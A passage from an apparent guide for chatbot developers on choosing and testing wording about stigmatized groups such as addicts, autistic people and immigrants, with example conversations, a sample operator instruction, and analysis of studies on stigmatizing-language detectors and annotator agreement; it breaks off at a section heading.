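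| The group | "Undocumented immigrant", which many immigrant organizations promote | People who fear deportation are hard to survey |
| Experts | Lawyers: the exact status, such as "overstayed a visa"; demographers: often "unauthorized immigrant" | The exact status is often unknown |
| Common usage | Varies with the political leaning of the speaker | Choosing the more common term means choosing a side |
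| The developer | A neutral description | Each side may consider its own term neutral |
| The state | "Undocumented noncitizen" at the immigration enforcement agencies in 2021; "illegal alien" in presidential orders of 2025 | The choice changes with the government |

The Library of Congress shows how hard it is for an expert body to stay out of the dispute. After a campaign by students at Dartmouth College, the Library announced in 2016 that it would stop using "illegal aliens" as a subject heading in its catalog. Republicans in Congress tried to make it keep the heading. In 2021, the Library replaced it with "noncitizens" and "illegal immigration".

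The Associated Press compromised in 2013 by telling its journalists to use "illegal" only for actions, so they could write "illegal immigration" but not "illegal immigrant". It also rejected "undocumented", except in quotations, and suggested phrases such as "living in the country illegally" or "without legal permission". Its executive editor, Kathleen Carroll, said the idea came partly from the agency's new advice on mental illness, which was to write that someone was "diagnosed with schizophrenia" instead of calling the person a schizophrenic.

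Changing the term probably won't change many readers' politics. Merolla, Ramakrishnan and Haynes (2013) compared "illegal", "undocumented" and "unauthorized" in survey experiments and found that the choice made little difference to people's opinions on immigration policy. A chatbot's choice of term may have more effect on whether readers trust the rest of its answer, as "homosexuals" did for the writer of the workplace message. Someone who sees the other side's word may assume the figures after it are slanted too.

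The Associated Press's approach is a sensible default for a chatbot with users on both sides of the immigration debate. "Immigrants living in the United States without legal permission" is long, but most people on either side would accept it as a description of someone who overstayed a visa. It works less well when the two sides disagree about the person's legal position. If someone crossed the border without permission and then applied for asylum, one side may say she is in the country illegally and the other that she is exercising a legal right. A model can then describe what she did by saying "she crossed the border without permission, applied for asylum and is waiting for a decision".

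## Writing a wording rule for conversations

A wording rule for conversations has to cover more than which term to prefer. A line in the system prompt telling a chatbot to write "alcohol use disorder" doesn't cover what to do when a patient calls himself an alcoholic, pastes in someone else's paragraph or asks for a translation. The rule also has to specify whether the model should ever comment on a user's choice of words.

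### Four kinds of rule

A developer could have the model follow a fixed list of terms, copy the user's wording, use the term most of the group prefers, or use a default term unless users describe themselves differently. The table applies each rule to messages from three American users.

| Rule | "I'm an addict" | "Why do junkies relapse?" | "I have autism" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | "person with a substance use disorder" | "people with a substance use disorder" | whichever form is on the list |
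| Mirror the user | "addict" | "junkies" | "have autism" |
| Follow the majority | "person with an addiction" | "people with an addiction" | "autistic" |
| Default that yields | "you" | "people addicted to drugs" | "have autism" |

A fixed list of replacement terms is the easiest rule to publish, dispute and check. It suits a leaflet, which has no particular reader to adapt to. In conversation it causes mistakes, because one replacement can't fit every use of a word. For instance, not every "drug user" has a substance use disorder. OpenAI has moved away from detailed style rules. Newsroom America reports that the revised Model Spec has a new subsection, "consider context carefully", on how a model should use conversations and stored memories to understand what people prefer.

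Mirroring the user's words, which models tend to do anyway, ensures that the user knows the words in the answer. But it also repeats insults, and it can make a user's self-contempt sound reasonable. *Words Matter* (Bouzoubaa, Aghakhani and Rezapour, 2024) gives an example of how people write about themselves in online drug communities: "No one should hire a junkie like me, I'm useless." A reply about how junkies can find work would confirm what the writer fears.

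The term most members of a group prefer is a sensible default when the model has no information about the user, but it is a poor reason to overrule someone who has stated a different preference. One British participant in the survey by Keating and colleagues found the pressure to say "autistic" as oppressive as the way non-autistic people talk about autism, and worse because it came from other autistic people. For some groups, such as people in prison, there is hardly any survey evidence of what most members prefer.

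A default that yields is the best of the four for conversation. Keating and colleagues similarly recommend asking people what they prefer or, if that isn't possible, considering what most of the group accepts and what the term implies. *Ableism in Applied Behavior Analysis*, a guide for practitioners of a behavioral therapy often used with autistic children, uses identity-first language throughout but advises switching for anyone who prefers person-first. A chatbot should seldom ask, though, because a woman worried about her brother's drinking doesn't want to answer a question about terminology first.

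This rule can also fail if "yield" means copying whatever users call themselves. Keating and colleagues, following the philosopher Robin Jeshion, describe two kinds of reclaimed term. Some, like "queer", eventually become ordinary words that anyone can use, while others remain for use only within the group. Several autistic participants accepted "autistics" from one another but found the noun dehumanizing from outsiders. A model can therefore adopt "autistic" or "have autism" from a user fairly safely, but should be slower to adopt a noun or an insult.

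### Choosing a term

A model, or a person writing its instructions, can work through the choice in this order:

1. Identify whom the term describes. It could be the user, someone the user knows, or a group. Treating all three alike would be simpler, but a user's authority over the word shrinks with distance. "I'm an addict" is a self-description, "my brother's an addict" is one relative's view, and "addicts always lie" is a claim about millions of people. If the message doesn't make clear who is meant, the model can usually answer without deciding.

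2. Note the term the user chose, if any. The model can repeat it, avoid it or replace it. Repeating is clearest and suits ordinary words such as "autism" or "drinking problem". Avoiding works for nouns and insults. Replacing makes sense when the user's word would cause a practical mistake, for example if someone calls a panic attack a heart attack. A later statement of preference should override an earlier one.

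3. Check the task. Someone asking for advice needs an answer in words that suit them, whereas an editor or translator works with words that belong to someone else.

4. Choose the least general wording that does the job. "You" or "your son" is often enough. If not, a fact such as "he drinks every day" may be. A condition name is useful when the user needs to look something up or ask a doctor about it, and a default term is necessary when the subject is a whole group. Any replacement should cover the same people as the original, which "person with prior convictions" does not do for "habitual offender".

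5. Decide whether to mention the choice. The model can use its own wording without comment, add a sentence, or explain at length. Silence should be the default, because the user asked about something else. A sentence is worthwhile if the user's wording would defeat the user's own purpose, and an explanation if the user asks for one.

The task changes the result most, because it determines whose wording the model should follow.

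| Task | Whose wording to follow | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | the user's for the user, otherwise the default | using a label where "you" would do |
| Editing | the author's | softening the author's opinion |
| Translation | the original speaker's, including the tone | making a rude speaker polite |
| Quotation | the source's, exactly | changing a word without saying so |
| Clinical record | the clinician's for diagnoses, the patient's for quoted remarks | recording a patient's guess as a diagnosis |
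| News copy | the publication's style guide | a phrase so vague that readers can't tell what happened |

An operator could turn all this into an instruction of about a hundred words:

> Call the user "you". If you need a term for the user's condition, use the user's own. If that term is an insult or a noun such as "addict", use it only if the user has asked you to. For someone the user knows, use a name or relationship ("your son"). For groups, use the terms in the list below. Never alter a quotation. When you edit or translate, keep the author's meaning and tone. Don't comment on the user's wording unless the user asks, or the wording would mislead readers or work against the user's aim. Keep any comment to one sentence, after the answer.

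The list still matters, but it now covers only groups. The operator should date it and name someone who can change it.

### Six conversations

Suppose a man writes, "I'm an addict, three years clean, and I'm having a tooth out on Friday. What do I tell the dentist about painkillers?" A bad reply begins, "Congratulations on your recovery! As a person with a substance use disorder, you should be cautious with opioids." This replaces his words "addict" and "clean" and delays the answer. A better reply is "Tell the dentist before Friday that you're an addict, three years clean, and ask for a plan that avoids opioids. Ibuprofen with acetaminophen often works well after an extraction, if both are safe for you."

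The better reply repeats "clean", which would count against it in an audit like Wang's, but the man is describing his own achievement. "Recovery" is not entirely neutral either. In *A UK national study of prevalence and correlates*, 52.4% of people who had overcome a drug or alcohol problem considered themselves to be in recovery, 28.6% never had, and about 19% once had but no longer did.

A mother writes, "My son has autism and starts school in September. What should I tell his teacher?" A good reply would be "Give the teacher one page about him: what upsets him, what calms him down, and how he shows that he needs a break." A bad one would open by telling her that many autistic people prefer "autistic child". The good reply doesn't need a term for his condition. If a later sentence does, "his autism" fits what she wrote and avoids the choice between "autistic child" and "child with autism".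 In each of the six countries that Keating and colleagues compared, more than 90% of autistic adults accepted the word "autism". If the son is old enough to prefer a term, the page should use it.

In the third case, the model tells a user that "as a person with autism" she can ask her employer for a quieter desk, and she corrects it, saying, "I'm autistic, not a person with autism." It would be a bad reply to apologize for three sentences and then explain that many organizations recommend person-first language out of respect, because that makes her defend a preference she has already stated. A good reply is "Autistic, got it. You could also ask for written instructions after meetings." The model should use "autistic" for her from then on, but not for a cousin who, she mentions later, prefers "has autism".

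Another user writes, "The junkie next door keeps leaving needles by the bins. What do I do?" A good reply is "Don't touch the needles with bare hands, and keep children away. Your local council or health department can tell you who collects them. If they're your neighbor's, a pharmacy or needle exchange may be able to give him a container for them." The reply says "if" because the user may not have seen who left the needles, and people with diabetes use them too. It would be a worse reply if it repeated "junkie" or asked the user to consider more compassionate language before dealing with the needles. If the user instead wanted a lobby notice calling the man a junkie, the model should object, because the notice would accuse him in front of his neighbors.

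A reporter asks for a headline on a state's decision to release 400 inmates early because its prisons are full. "400 justice-impacted individuals to reenter community" is a bad answer because many readers won't realize that it is about prisoners. "State puts 400 felons back on streets" is alarming, and it may be false if some of them were convicted only of misdemeanors. Without lecturing the reporter about the word "inmates", the model could offer "State frees 400 prisoners early to ease crowding" and "State frees 400 people from prison early to ease crowding". Both are accurate, and the second is nine characters longer, so the reporter can choose based on the newspaper's style guide and the space available.

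Finally, a historian asks for a summary of an 1887 asylum record that reads "Female, 34, imbecile, of dirty habits." A good summary would state that the asylum "classed the woman, aged 34, as an 'imbecile'", and explain the old category if the historian's readers may not know it. The quotation marks attribute the judgment to the asylum. It would be a mistake to write that the asylum admitted a woman with an intellectual disability, because the doctors of 1887 used "imbecile" for people they considered less impaired than "idiots", and nobody can tell from one line whether she would receive any diagnosis today. An exact transcription also helps other researchers, who will search the archive for the clerk's word.

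### Correcting users who didn't ask

Many autistic people have had their wording corrected without asking for it. Several participants in a study by Keating and colleagues reported that non-autistic people had changed their "autistic person" to "person with autism", and one said that professionals did this when participants were describing themselves. They felt that others were dismissing their experience, and some felt less safe. *Neurodiversity-Affirming Applied Behavior Analysis* describes person-first language as so widespread that many people are corrected for how they talk about themselves. These accounts show that correction can do harm, but not how often it happens.

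A model can also be too cautious. One participant was hurt more by people who seemed to be "walking on eggshells" than by people who used the wrong word, and worried that nervous people would leave them out of social activities. A chatbot that apologizes before every mention of autism would have a similar effect.

*Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) tested how people react when a chatbot corrects them. The study asked 158 people to imagine plans such as eating a pizza or watering plants with a hosepipe. For some participants, the chatbot bluntly told them not to. For others, it politely suggested an alternative. In a third version, it seemed to let its disapproval slip out before offering something milder. Each person tried two scenarios and described how the reply had affected their plan.

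The polite version worked best. People intended to change their plan in 33% of the answers about it, compared with 22% for the apparent slip and 11% for the blunt version. The blunt version also made people angrier and made them feel that the chatbot was threatening their freedom to choose. One participant admitted that the chatbot was right but wanted to watch television out of spite, saying, "I don't want a technological parent". The apparent slip made people about as angry as the blunt version, so a model would probably gain little by hinting that it dislikes a word.

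Tone may not explain the whole difference. Some of the polite messages gave a reason, such as health or a smaller carbon footprint, while the blunt examples only named the forbidden action and its replacement. The plans were also imaginary, and they concerned behavior rather than words. Someone who has called himself an addict for twenty years might react more strongly than someone imagining a plan to use a hosepipe, or might not mind. The experiment still makes it unlikely that a bare "You should say 'person with a substance use disorder'" would persuade many people.

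Researchers have also studied replies to people who insult others online, which is closer to the case of the man who called his neighbor a junkie. *Echoes of Discord* (2025) warns that people who post hateful comments may feel coerced by such replies, hold their beliefs more firmly and respond with something worse. *Perceiving and Countering Hate* (2024) summarizes a 2021 field experiment on Twitter that compared three kinds of reply to xenophobic posts. Appeals to empathy led more people to delete their posts, but jokes and warnings about consequences did not.

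A public reply can also support the people under attack or influence bystanders, but neither group is present in a private chat. A chatbot that objects to "junkie" can affect only the user, so it should choose the response most likely to persuade them. It could mention that the neighbor might use a needle container if he had one, which treats him as someone who can cooperate and helps with the problem the user raised.

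Using a different word without comment is also a correction, but a mild one. Language teachers call this a recast. If a pupil says "he goed", the teacher answers, "Yes, he went." In a study of French immersion classes in Canada, Lyster and Ranta (1997) found that pupils responded to only 31% of recasts as corrections. That is a weakness in teaching but mostly an advantage for a chatbot, because the user can ignore the new word or adopt it.

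Readers may adopt a model's wording, or at least its attitude, though the evidence is slight. In Mittal and colleagues' two-week experiment, participants wrote daily comments on what they had read about opioid addiction. Derogatory labels such as "junkies" were a theme in 37 of 136 comments from people who had read a model's answers and in 50 of 136 from people who had read Reddit users' answers. The difference could be due to chance, and the two sets of answers differed in much more than their labels.

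An unrequested comment about wording helps when it gives users information they need for their own purpose. Suppose a man says he has Asperger's syndrome and asks how to apply for support at university. Some autistic people dislike the term because Hans Asperger worked with the Nazi regime, while others keep it because it was their diagnosis. The model has no reason to bring up that dispute, but it could add, "The form may list this as autism spectrum disorder", because he might otherwise miss the right box. Similarly, someone writing to a Deaf club would probably want to know before sending the letter that "hearing impaired" could annoy its members.

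### Editing what other people wrote

A model can go too far even when users ask it to make a text less stigmatizing, as an early attempt to automate such editing shows. Bouzoubaa and colleagues collected posts from four general and medical forums on Reddit, two of them for doctors and nurses. They give the number of posts as over 1.2 million in one place and 1.51 million in another. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to find 16,277 posts about drugs, and GPT-4 classified 3,207 of these as containing stigmatizing language. About 1,950 of those were directed at other people and 1,199 at the writer, while 59 concerned institutions such as the courts.

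GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3 then rewrote posts directed at other people, producing 1,649 pairs of original and revised texts. Each model received three sets of instructions. The first asked only for a less stigmatizing version. The second also explained labeling, stereotyping, separation and discrimination, following Link and Phelan. The third also described the post's emotion and style and asked the model to keep them. Five reviewers compared the results for 110 posts and picked the best on each criterion.

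| GPT-4's instructions | Best overall | Least stigmatizing | Most faithful to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 6 | 40 | 2 |
| Explanation of stigma | 24 | 7 | 33 |
| Explanation, plus emotion and style | 37 | 18 | 49 |

Llama 3 won the remaining comparisons. Without guidance, GPT-4 removed the most stigma, but largely by removing what the author had said. One post called decriminalizing drugs "a dangerous and dumb idea". GPT-4 changed this to "a complex and controversial topic that merits a thoughtful discussion", which no longer shows that the author opposed the policy.

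The most detailed instructions worked much better, but even the example that Bouzoubaa and colleagues present as a success changes the meaning. The original post said, "I have no empathy for drug addicts." In the revision, this became the milder "I find it difficult to empathize with individuals facing substance use challenges." Elsewhere in the post, a remark that people who start using drugs usually end up dead became one about "heartbreaking" outcomes. The researchers also compared the originals and revisions with software that counts types of words, and found no significant differences. That is some evidence that the revisions kept the style, but such counts can't show whether they kept the opinions.

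A more careful edit of the post about decriminalization would change "druggies" to "people who use drugs" and keep "dangerous and dumb", so the post would still express the author's hostility. Making the argument less hostile is a separate request, and the model can ask whether the user wants that before changing the argument.

Bouzoubaa and colleagues sensibly left out the 1,199 posts in which people stigmatized themselves. Some of those posts expressed a wish to overdose. If a user asks for help rewording a message like that about themselves, the model should respond to the danger before editing the text.

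In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) asked disabled people what they thought of such edits. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote seven short stories about disabled characters. One group of disabled participants marked wording they considered ableist and suggested changes, which the researchers merged into one set of comments per story. GPT-4o also produced a set of comments for each story. A second group of 106 disabled people then judged both sets, believing both came from AI.

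Participants agreed with about 72% of the comments in each of the two sets, GPT-4o's and the human one. Overall, 44% preferred GPT-4o's comments, 23% preferred the human ones and 33% had no preference. Participants found GPT-4o's comments clearer and more consistent. This doesn't show that GPT-4o edits better than a disabled editor, because the human set combined several people's suggestions into summaries that GPT-4o drafted and the researchers corrected. Comments assembled this way are likely to be wordy and inconsistent, which is what participants disliked about the human set.

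Their complaints about GPT-4o are more useful to someone writing a rule. The model sometimes removed a disability that mattered to the story, including one character's deafness. It also softened passages where a fiction writer might want to show prejudice. Participants asked for several alternatives instead of one correction, and for an acknowledgment that people disagree about what is ableist. The first group's agreement on individual sentences was only slight to moderate, which supports that request. Nearly all the participants who judged the comments had chosen to take part in a study of language, and all had some training or coursework on diversity or disability, so other disabled writers may have less patience with such edits.

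Medical notes need a different kind of editing, because the stigma is often in the verbs. "Claims to be in pain" suggests that the patient is lying, while "reports pain" does not. *Artificial Intolerance* includes a note-rewriting prompt that targets blame for the patient's condition, doubt about the patient's honesty, and unflattering remarks about character, including irrelevant social details. The prompt also requires the model to preserve clinical accuracy, which can be difficult. "Refused insulin" may sound judgmental, but the next doctor needs to know that the patient didn't take it. "Declined insulin because of the cost" is fairer and more informative, but the model must use it only if the patient gave that reason. A clinician should approve any change before it enters the record.

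### Plain language

A respectful term is of little use to someone who doesn't understand it. Sundaram and colleagues interviewed eleven patients in Boston, who wanted plain language. Six of them had no education beyond high school, whereas most of the clinicians had doctorates. Some clinicians objected to the length of person-first phrases, and one intensive care doctor complained of spending more time finding the right word than caring for the patient.

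Plain wording can still avoid noun labels. "He is addicted to heroin" is as easy to understand as "he is a heroin addict". If the reader will see a clinical term on a form or hear it from a doctor, the model can include it once with its meaning, as in "alcohol use disorder, which means someone finds it hard to control their drinking and it is causing harm".

Even a plain term can mislead readers in another country. In Britain, "learning disability" usually means what Americans call an intellectual disability, while in the United States it usually means a condition such as dyslexia. If a British mother uses the phrase about her daughter, a model that assumes the American meaning could give advice about reading when the mother needs advice about supported housing. A description such as "needs help with cooking and money" would avoid the confusion.

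### Other languages

A rule to "put the person first" doesn't translate well. French usually places adjectives after nouns, so *personne autiste* ("autistic person") already begins with "person". French speakers can still contrast it with *personne avec autisme* ("person with autism"), which uses "with" instead of an adjective, but a test of word order alone would miss the difference. Japanese, like Chinese, puts the description before the noun. *Shogai no aru hito*, translated as "person with a disability", is literally "disability-having person", and putting *hito* ("person") first would break the grammar.

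Spanish speakers normally leave out "a" when they say what someone is, so *soy adicto* can mean either "I'm addicted" or "I'm an addict". A model translating a patient's words into English has to choose, and a doctor may read the two versions differently. "I'm addicted" is the safer choice if nothing in the conversation settles it, because it doesn't add a noun label the patient may not have intended. If the patient is introducing himself at a Narcotics Anonymous meeting, "I'm an addict" is the better translation.

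A translator also has to preserve insults. If a witness called someone the Spanish equivalent of "junkie", a court needs to know that, and "person who uses drugs" would conceal the witness's hostility. For text the model writes itself, the operator needs a separate list of default terms for each language, written with native speakers who have the condition. Preferences can differ between languages as much as they do between American and Dutch autistic adults.

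## Testing whether a model follows the rule

A small team can test a wording rule in a few days with a script, a spreadsheet and several people to read the answers. Under the rule for conversations, a model should use the right terms, respect what users call themselves, leave quotations alone and avoid needless comments, so counting listed words would test only part of it.

### Building the test

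The basic tool is a set of prompts that are identical except for the user's term. One version of the sister's question could be "My brother drinks most of a bottle of vodka a day. His doctor says he's an alcoholic. How do I get him into treatment?" In a second, the doctor would say that he has alcohol use disorder, and in a third, that he is drinking far too much. Every version should include the doctor, because "he has alcohol use disorder" suggests a diagnosis, and the model might respond to the diagnosis instead of the wording. The third version shows the model's default wording. If the model writes "alcoholic" in 10% of its answers to that version and 45% of its answers to the first, the 35-point gap is probably mirroring.

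*Artificial Intolerance* used matched prompts to test models' clinical decisions. For each of four conditions, clinical experts wrote a neutral description of a patient and stigmatizing versions of it. The researchers then made 128 variants of each description with different patient demographics, so the results wouldn't depend on one imaginary person. They also shuffled the answer options, since models can favor an option because of its position. A small team can also vary the brother's age, job and name, as long as it makes the same changes in every version.

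The team should run each prompt several times because answers vary, but new questions help more than extra runs. Suppose a team runs 24 questions five times each, giving 120 answers per version, and 20% of the answers contain a bad term. If all 120 answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points. If the five answers to each question always agreed, the team would effectively have only 24 results, and the margin would be about 16 points.

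Some mistakes appear only in longer conversations. A script could have the user say "I'm autistic, not a person with autism", ask about something else for two turns, and then request a letter to an employer. The letter shows whether the model still uses "autistic". Another script could introduce a cousin who prefers "has autism", to check that the model doesn't apply the user's preference to him. The team should write the user's later turns so that they make sense whatever the model has said.

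Whoever writes the instruction should not see all the test prompts in advance. Otherwise they may tune the instruction to those prompts, and the model could do well on the test but badly with real users.

### What to count

| Error | Example | Count it as a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Stigmatizing term | the model writes "junkies" in its own voice | all answers |
| Overridden self-description | a user says "I'm autistic" and the model writes "as a person with autism" | conversations in which users describe themselves |
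| Needless correction | the model explains why "addict" is hurtful to a man asking about dental painkillers | conversations in which the rule calls for no comment |
| Altered quotation | the model changes "imbecile" inside quotation marks | quotations the model had to reproduce |

Each type of error needs to be measured as a share of the answers where it could occur. If a model overrides 5 of 20 self-descriptions, it fails a quarter of the users who describe themselves, but those five errors would be only 1% of 500 answers. The team should also report four separate results instead of one combined score. A model that replaced every "addict" with "person with a substance use disorder" would do perfectly on stigmatizing terms but badly on self-descriptions and quotations.

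A script can check quotations by searching the answer for the exact original words. Judging the other errors requires context. For example, "Alcohol use disorder, which many people call alcoholism" contains a word that may be on the list, but the rule allows the model to mention it. People can check a few hundred answers by reading them, but for many thousands, a team needs a detector, a program that marks answers likely to contain an error.

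### Three kinds of detector

A keyword search looks for listed terms. A prompted model reads each text and answers a question such as "Does this contain stigmatizing language?", sometimes with guidelines or examples. A fine-tuned model is trained further on texts that people have labeled. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* (Sethi, Caskey and colleagues, 2026) compared all three on more than 77,000 intensive care notes, using the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 as the model. The fine-tuned version correctly classified 97.2% of the test notes and 97.9% of a set of notes from another hospital system.

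They also reported F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with sensitivity (the share of bad notes that the detector finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 for stigmatizing notes and the F1 for other notes. A perfect score is 1.

| Detector | All test notes | Test notes containing a listed term | Other hospitals, half the notes stigmatizing | Other hospitals, actual mix |
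|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.680 | 0.340 | 0.849 | 0.699 |
| Model prompted with guidelines | 0.890 | 0.690 | not tested | not tested |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.970 | 0.896 | 0.978 | 0.759 |

The fine-tuned model's biggest advantage was on notes that contained a listed term, where a detector has to use context to tell whether the term is stigmatizing. The word "junky" may describe a cough, and a doctor who writes "stinking drunk" may be quoting the patient. Sethi and colleagues did not count words attributed to the patient as stigmatizing. A team testing a chatbot needs the same exception for users' own words and for quotations.

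The keyword search did worse than it needed to because it compared one word at a time with the list, so it could miss a phrase such as "alcohol abuse" or a word followed by a comma. The researchers had used a keyword search to collect the notes, and every note they labeled stigmatizing contained a listed term. By a rough calculation from their counts, marking every test note that contained a listed term as stigmatizing would have given a macro F1 of about 0.86, close to the prompted model's 0.89. A team should therefore try a careful keyword search before paying for anything else.

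The researchers labeled any note that lacked a listed term as non-stigmatizing without reading it, so the 97.2% figure mostly measures agreement with a word list that an addiction specialist had corrected for context. Some of the labels were wrong. When the specialist reviewed the models' apparent false alarms, 10 of the fine-tuned model's 93 and 22 of the prompted model's 186 did contain stigmatizing language.

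Sethi and colleagues conclude that the models can find stigmatizing language absent from their training data. The example they give, "alcoholic cirrhosis", is poor evidence of that ability because it was one of the most common stigmatizing phrases in their own labeled notes, appearing in 4,799 of them.

Fine-tuning took about six hours on eight specialized processors, but labeling the data usually takes more work. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* (Chen, Alfred and Cohen, 2025) reports an F1 of 0.901 for a model prompted with 32 labeled sentences and 0.931 for one fine-tuned on 3,543. For a small team, collecting 32 good examples is much more realistic than collecting 3,543. The fine-tuned models' accuracy also varied more with the patient's sex, age and race.

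A prompted model's results can depend heavily on how a team sets it up. In *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models*, Xavier, Carrington and Lambert (2026) tested two small Llama models on 3,643 clinical notes, about half of them stigmatizing. They tried twelve combinations of model size, examples and temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Depending on the combination, the models found between 2% and 94% of the stigmatizing notes.

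| Model and settings | Stigmatizing notes found | Other notes correctly passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, temperature 0.25, no examples | 2.0% | 99.7% | 51.9% |
| 8 billion parameters, temperature 0.25, no examples | 15.2% | 98.3% | 57.6% |
| 8 billion parameters, temperature 0.25, six examples | 94.1% | 47.4% | 70.2% |

Giving the models examples affected the results far more than changing the temperature. Without examples, the models flagged almost no notes as stigmatizing. With six, the larger model flagged nearly all the stigmatizing notes, but also more than half of the others, including neutral descriptions of complicated illnesses. The task was probably harder than Sethi's because the labels covered implied blame and disbelief, as in "refused to cooperate again", as well as listed terms.

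All these detectors used models that are small by current standards, so today's leading models would probably do better. A team still needs to measure its own detector, with the exact prompt and settings it will use, on a few hundred chatbot answers that people have labeled. A score on hospital notes doesn't show how well the detector would handle a conversation about a brother's drinking.

### Why a good detector can raise mostly false alarms

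The share of a detector's alarms that are right depends on how common bad answers are. Suppose a detector flags 97% of bad answers (its sensitivity) and passes 97% of good ones (its specificity). In the test by Yichen Wang and colleagues, 35.4% of answers contained a stigmatizing term before the models received an instruction. At that rate, 1,000 answers would include 354 bad ones, and the detector would flag 343 of them. It would also flag 19 of the 646 good ones, so about 95% of its alarms would be right.

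After the instruction, only 6.3% of answers contained a stigmatizing term. In 1,000 answers, the detector would flag 61 of the 63 bad ones, but also 28 of the 937 good ones. Only about 68% of its flags would now be correct, although the detector hasn't changed.

| Share of texts that are bad | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 35.4% (Wang's test without an instruction) | 94.7% |
| 6.3% (Wang's test with an instruction) | 68.5% |
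| 0.72% (Sethi's notes from other hospitals) | 19.0% |

This is the main reason that the macro F1 in Sethi's test fell from 0.978 to 0.759 when the researchers used the actual mix of notes, in which only 2,072 of 288,130 were stigmatizing. If the fine-tuned model still found 97% of the stigmatizing notes, a score of 0.759 implies that about 36% of the notes it flagged were stigmatizing. That is better than the 19% in the table because the model would have wrongly flagged only about 1.3% of the other notes. With the most accurate setting in Xavier and colleagues' test, only about 11% of the flagged texts would be bad if 6.3% of all texts were.

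False alarms also make an improvement look smaller. In Wang's test, the hypothetical detector would mark 36.3% of answers before the instruction and 8.9% after it, a fall of 75%, when the real fall was 82%. A team that knows its detector's error rates can correct for this:

Actual share = (share marked − false alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

For the answers after the instruction, this gives (8.9 − 3) ÷ (97 − 3), or 6.3%. The correction works only if the error rates were measured on similar answers, and it becomes unreliable when bad answers are about as rare as false alarms.

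Accuracy comparisons can also mislead when a larger share of one set of texts is stigmatizing. Xavier and colleagues report 69.4% accuracy for emergency doctors' notes but only 55.8% for nursing-style "plan of care" notes. The models handled both about equally well, finding 39% of the stigmatizing emergency notes and 35% of the stigmatizing care plans, and correctly clearing 84% and 87% of the rest. Accuracy was lower for care plans because 60% of them were stigmatizing, compared with 33% of the emergency notes, and the models missed most stigmatizing notes of both kinds. If 33% of the care plans had been stigmatizing, accuracy for them would have been about 70%. A team comparing a chatbot's answers about addiction and autism could likewise mistake a difference in the mix of texts for a difference in performance.

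With 1,000 answers, the practical solution is for people to read all 89 that the detector flags, plus a random sample of the rest to look for errors it missed. The sample is especially important for finding answers that override a person's self-description, because a detector of stigmatizing terms would not flag "as a person with autism".

### Whose judgment counts

People have to label the answers used to check a detector, and they often disagree. Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2024), in *AUTALIC*, collected 2,400 sentences about autism from Reddit and had three of their nine annotators judge whether each sentence was ableist toward autistic people. The annotators were student researchers, and at least three described themselves as neurodivergent, a broader term than autistic. All nine attended an orientation on the history of ableism and could consult a glossary.

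The annotators' agreement was still low, with an average kappa of 0.25. Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Because the annotators marked only about 14% of sentences as ableist, two people guessing at that rate would agree about 76% of the time. A kappa of 0.25 means the annotators agreed about 82% of the time. Reporting the 82% without the chance rate would make the labels seem much more reliable than they were.

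Many disagreements came from not knowing who was speaking. "Low-functioning" might be an insult from a stranger, but an autistic person asking for help might also use the term. In 48 of the 100 most disputed sentences, the writer used medical terms or stereotypes. Models often ignored who was speaking. Llama 3 marked as ableist 42 sentences that all the human annotators had considered acceptable, and 29 of these came from discussions within the autistic community. A test that used such a model as its judge would penalize a chatbot for repeating an autistic user's own words.

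The wording of the judge's instructions can matter too. The researchers asked models whether each sentence was "ableist toward people with autism", "ableist toward autistic people" or "anti-autistic". Without examples in the prompt, the first two versions gave similar F1 scores, such as 0.23 and 0.19 for Gemma 2, but "anti-autistic" raised Gemma's score to 0.33. DeepSeek's scores stayed between 0.57 and 0.59. For these older models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the choice between person-first and identity-first wording made less difference than how the question described the prejudice.

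In their 2026 study of rewriting, Rizvi and colleagues also had models judge ableism while playing an autistic person. One prompt began "You are an autistic person" and another "You are a person with autism". The researchers didn't publish separate scores for the two prompts, so the study doesn't show whether this wording changed the models' judgments. Even separate scores would not have isolated its effect, because the question changed too, from ableism "toward autistic people" to ableism "toward people with autism".

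The study is more informative about how the judgments of a model playing an autistic person differ from those of autistic people. Two autistic adults recognized "Was autism speak good back in the day" as a question about Autism Speaks, a charity that many autistic people dislike. A Mistral model interpreted it as a question about how autistic people talk. DeepSeek-R1 gave the label "ableist" to someone's funny story about their mother denying their autism. When a sentence was ambiguous, the two adults sometimes declined to choose a label, while most models called it anti-autistic. The detailed comparison covered only 15 sentences, but it is a good reason to give raters a "can't tell" option and not to replace them with a model imitating them.

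A team must also decide how to combine raters' judgments, since a majority vote lets two non-autistic raters overrule one autistic rater. In *Beyond Keywords* (2025), Rizvi and colleagues measured annotators' autistic traits, their stated acceptance of autistic people and, with a reaction-time task, their automatic associations with autism. To give some annotators more weight, they scaled each score from 0 to 1, averaged the three, and divided the result by the average for the annotator's team.

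Suppose three annotators' averages are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, so their weights are 1.6, 1.0 and 0.4. If only the first considers a sentence ableist, the vote is 2 to 1 against, but the weighted share in favor is 1.6 ÷ 3, or 53%. With a cutoff of 50%, the sentence would count as ableist.

Weighting raters by a trait questionnaire and an acceptance score gives more influence to people who are likely to know the community, but it also assumes that people with high acceptance scores have the correct attitudes. The questionnaire doesn't establish that someone is autistic, and an autistic rater with a low acceptance score could lose influence over the language used about autistic people. A small team can avoid complicated weights by reporting results separately for raters with and without the condition. If autistic raters consider 20% of answers disrespectful and other raters 5%, a developer needs to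 see both figures.

Raters should include people who resemble the chatbot's users. The team should pay raters and not tell them which model or instruction produced an answer. When a model replaces a term that a user chose for themselves, the best judge is often someone who also uses that term for themselves, because raters must decide whether the reply would feel like a correction.

### What careful wording can hide

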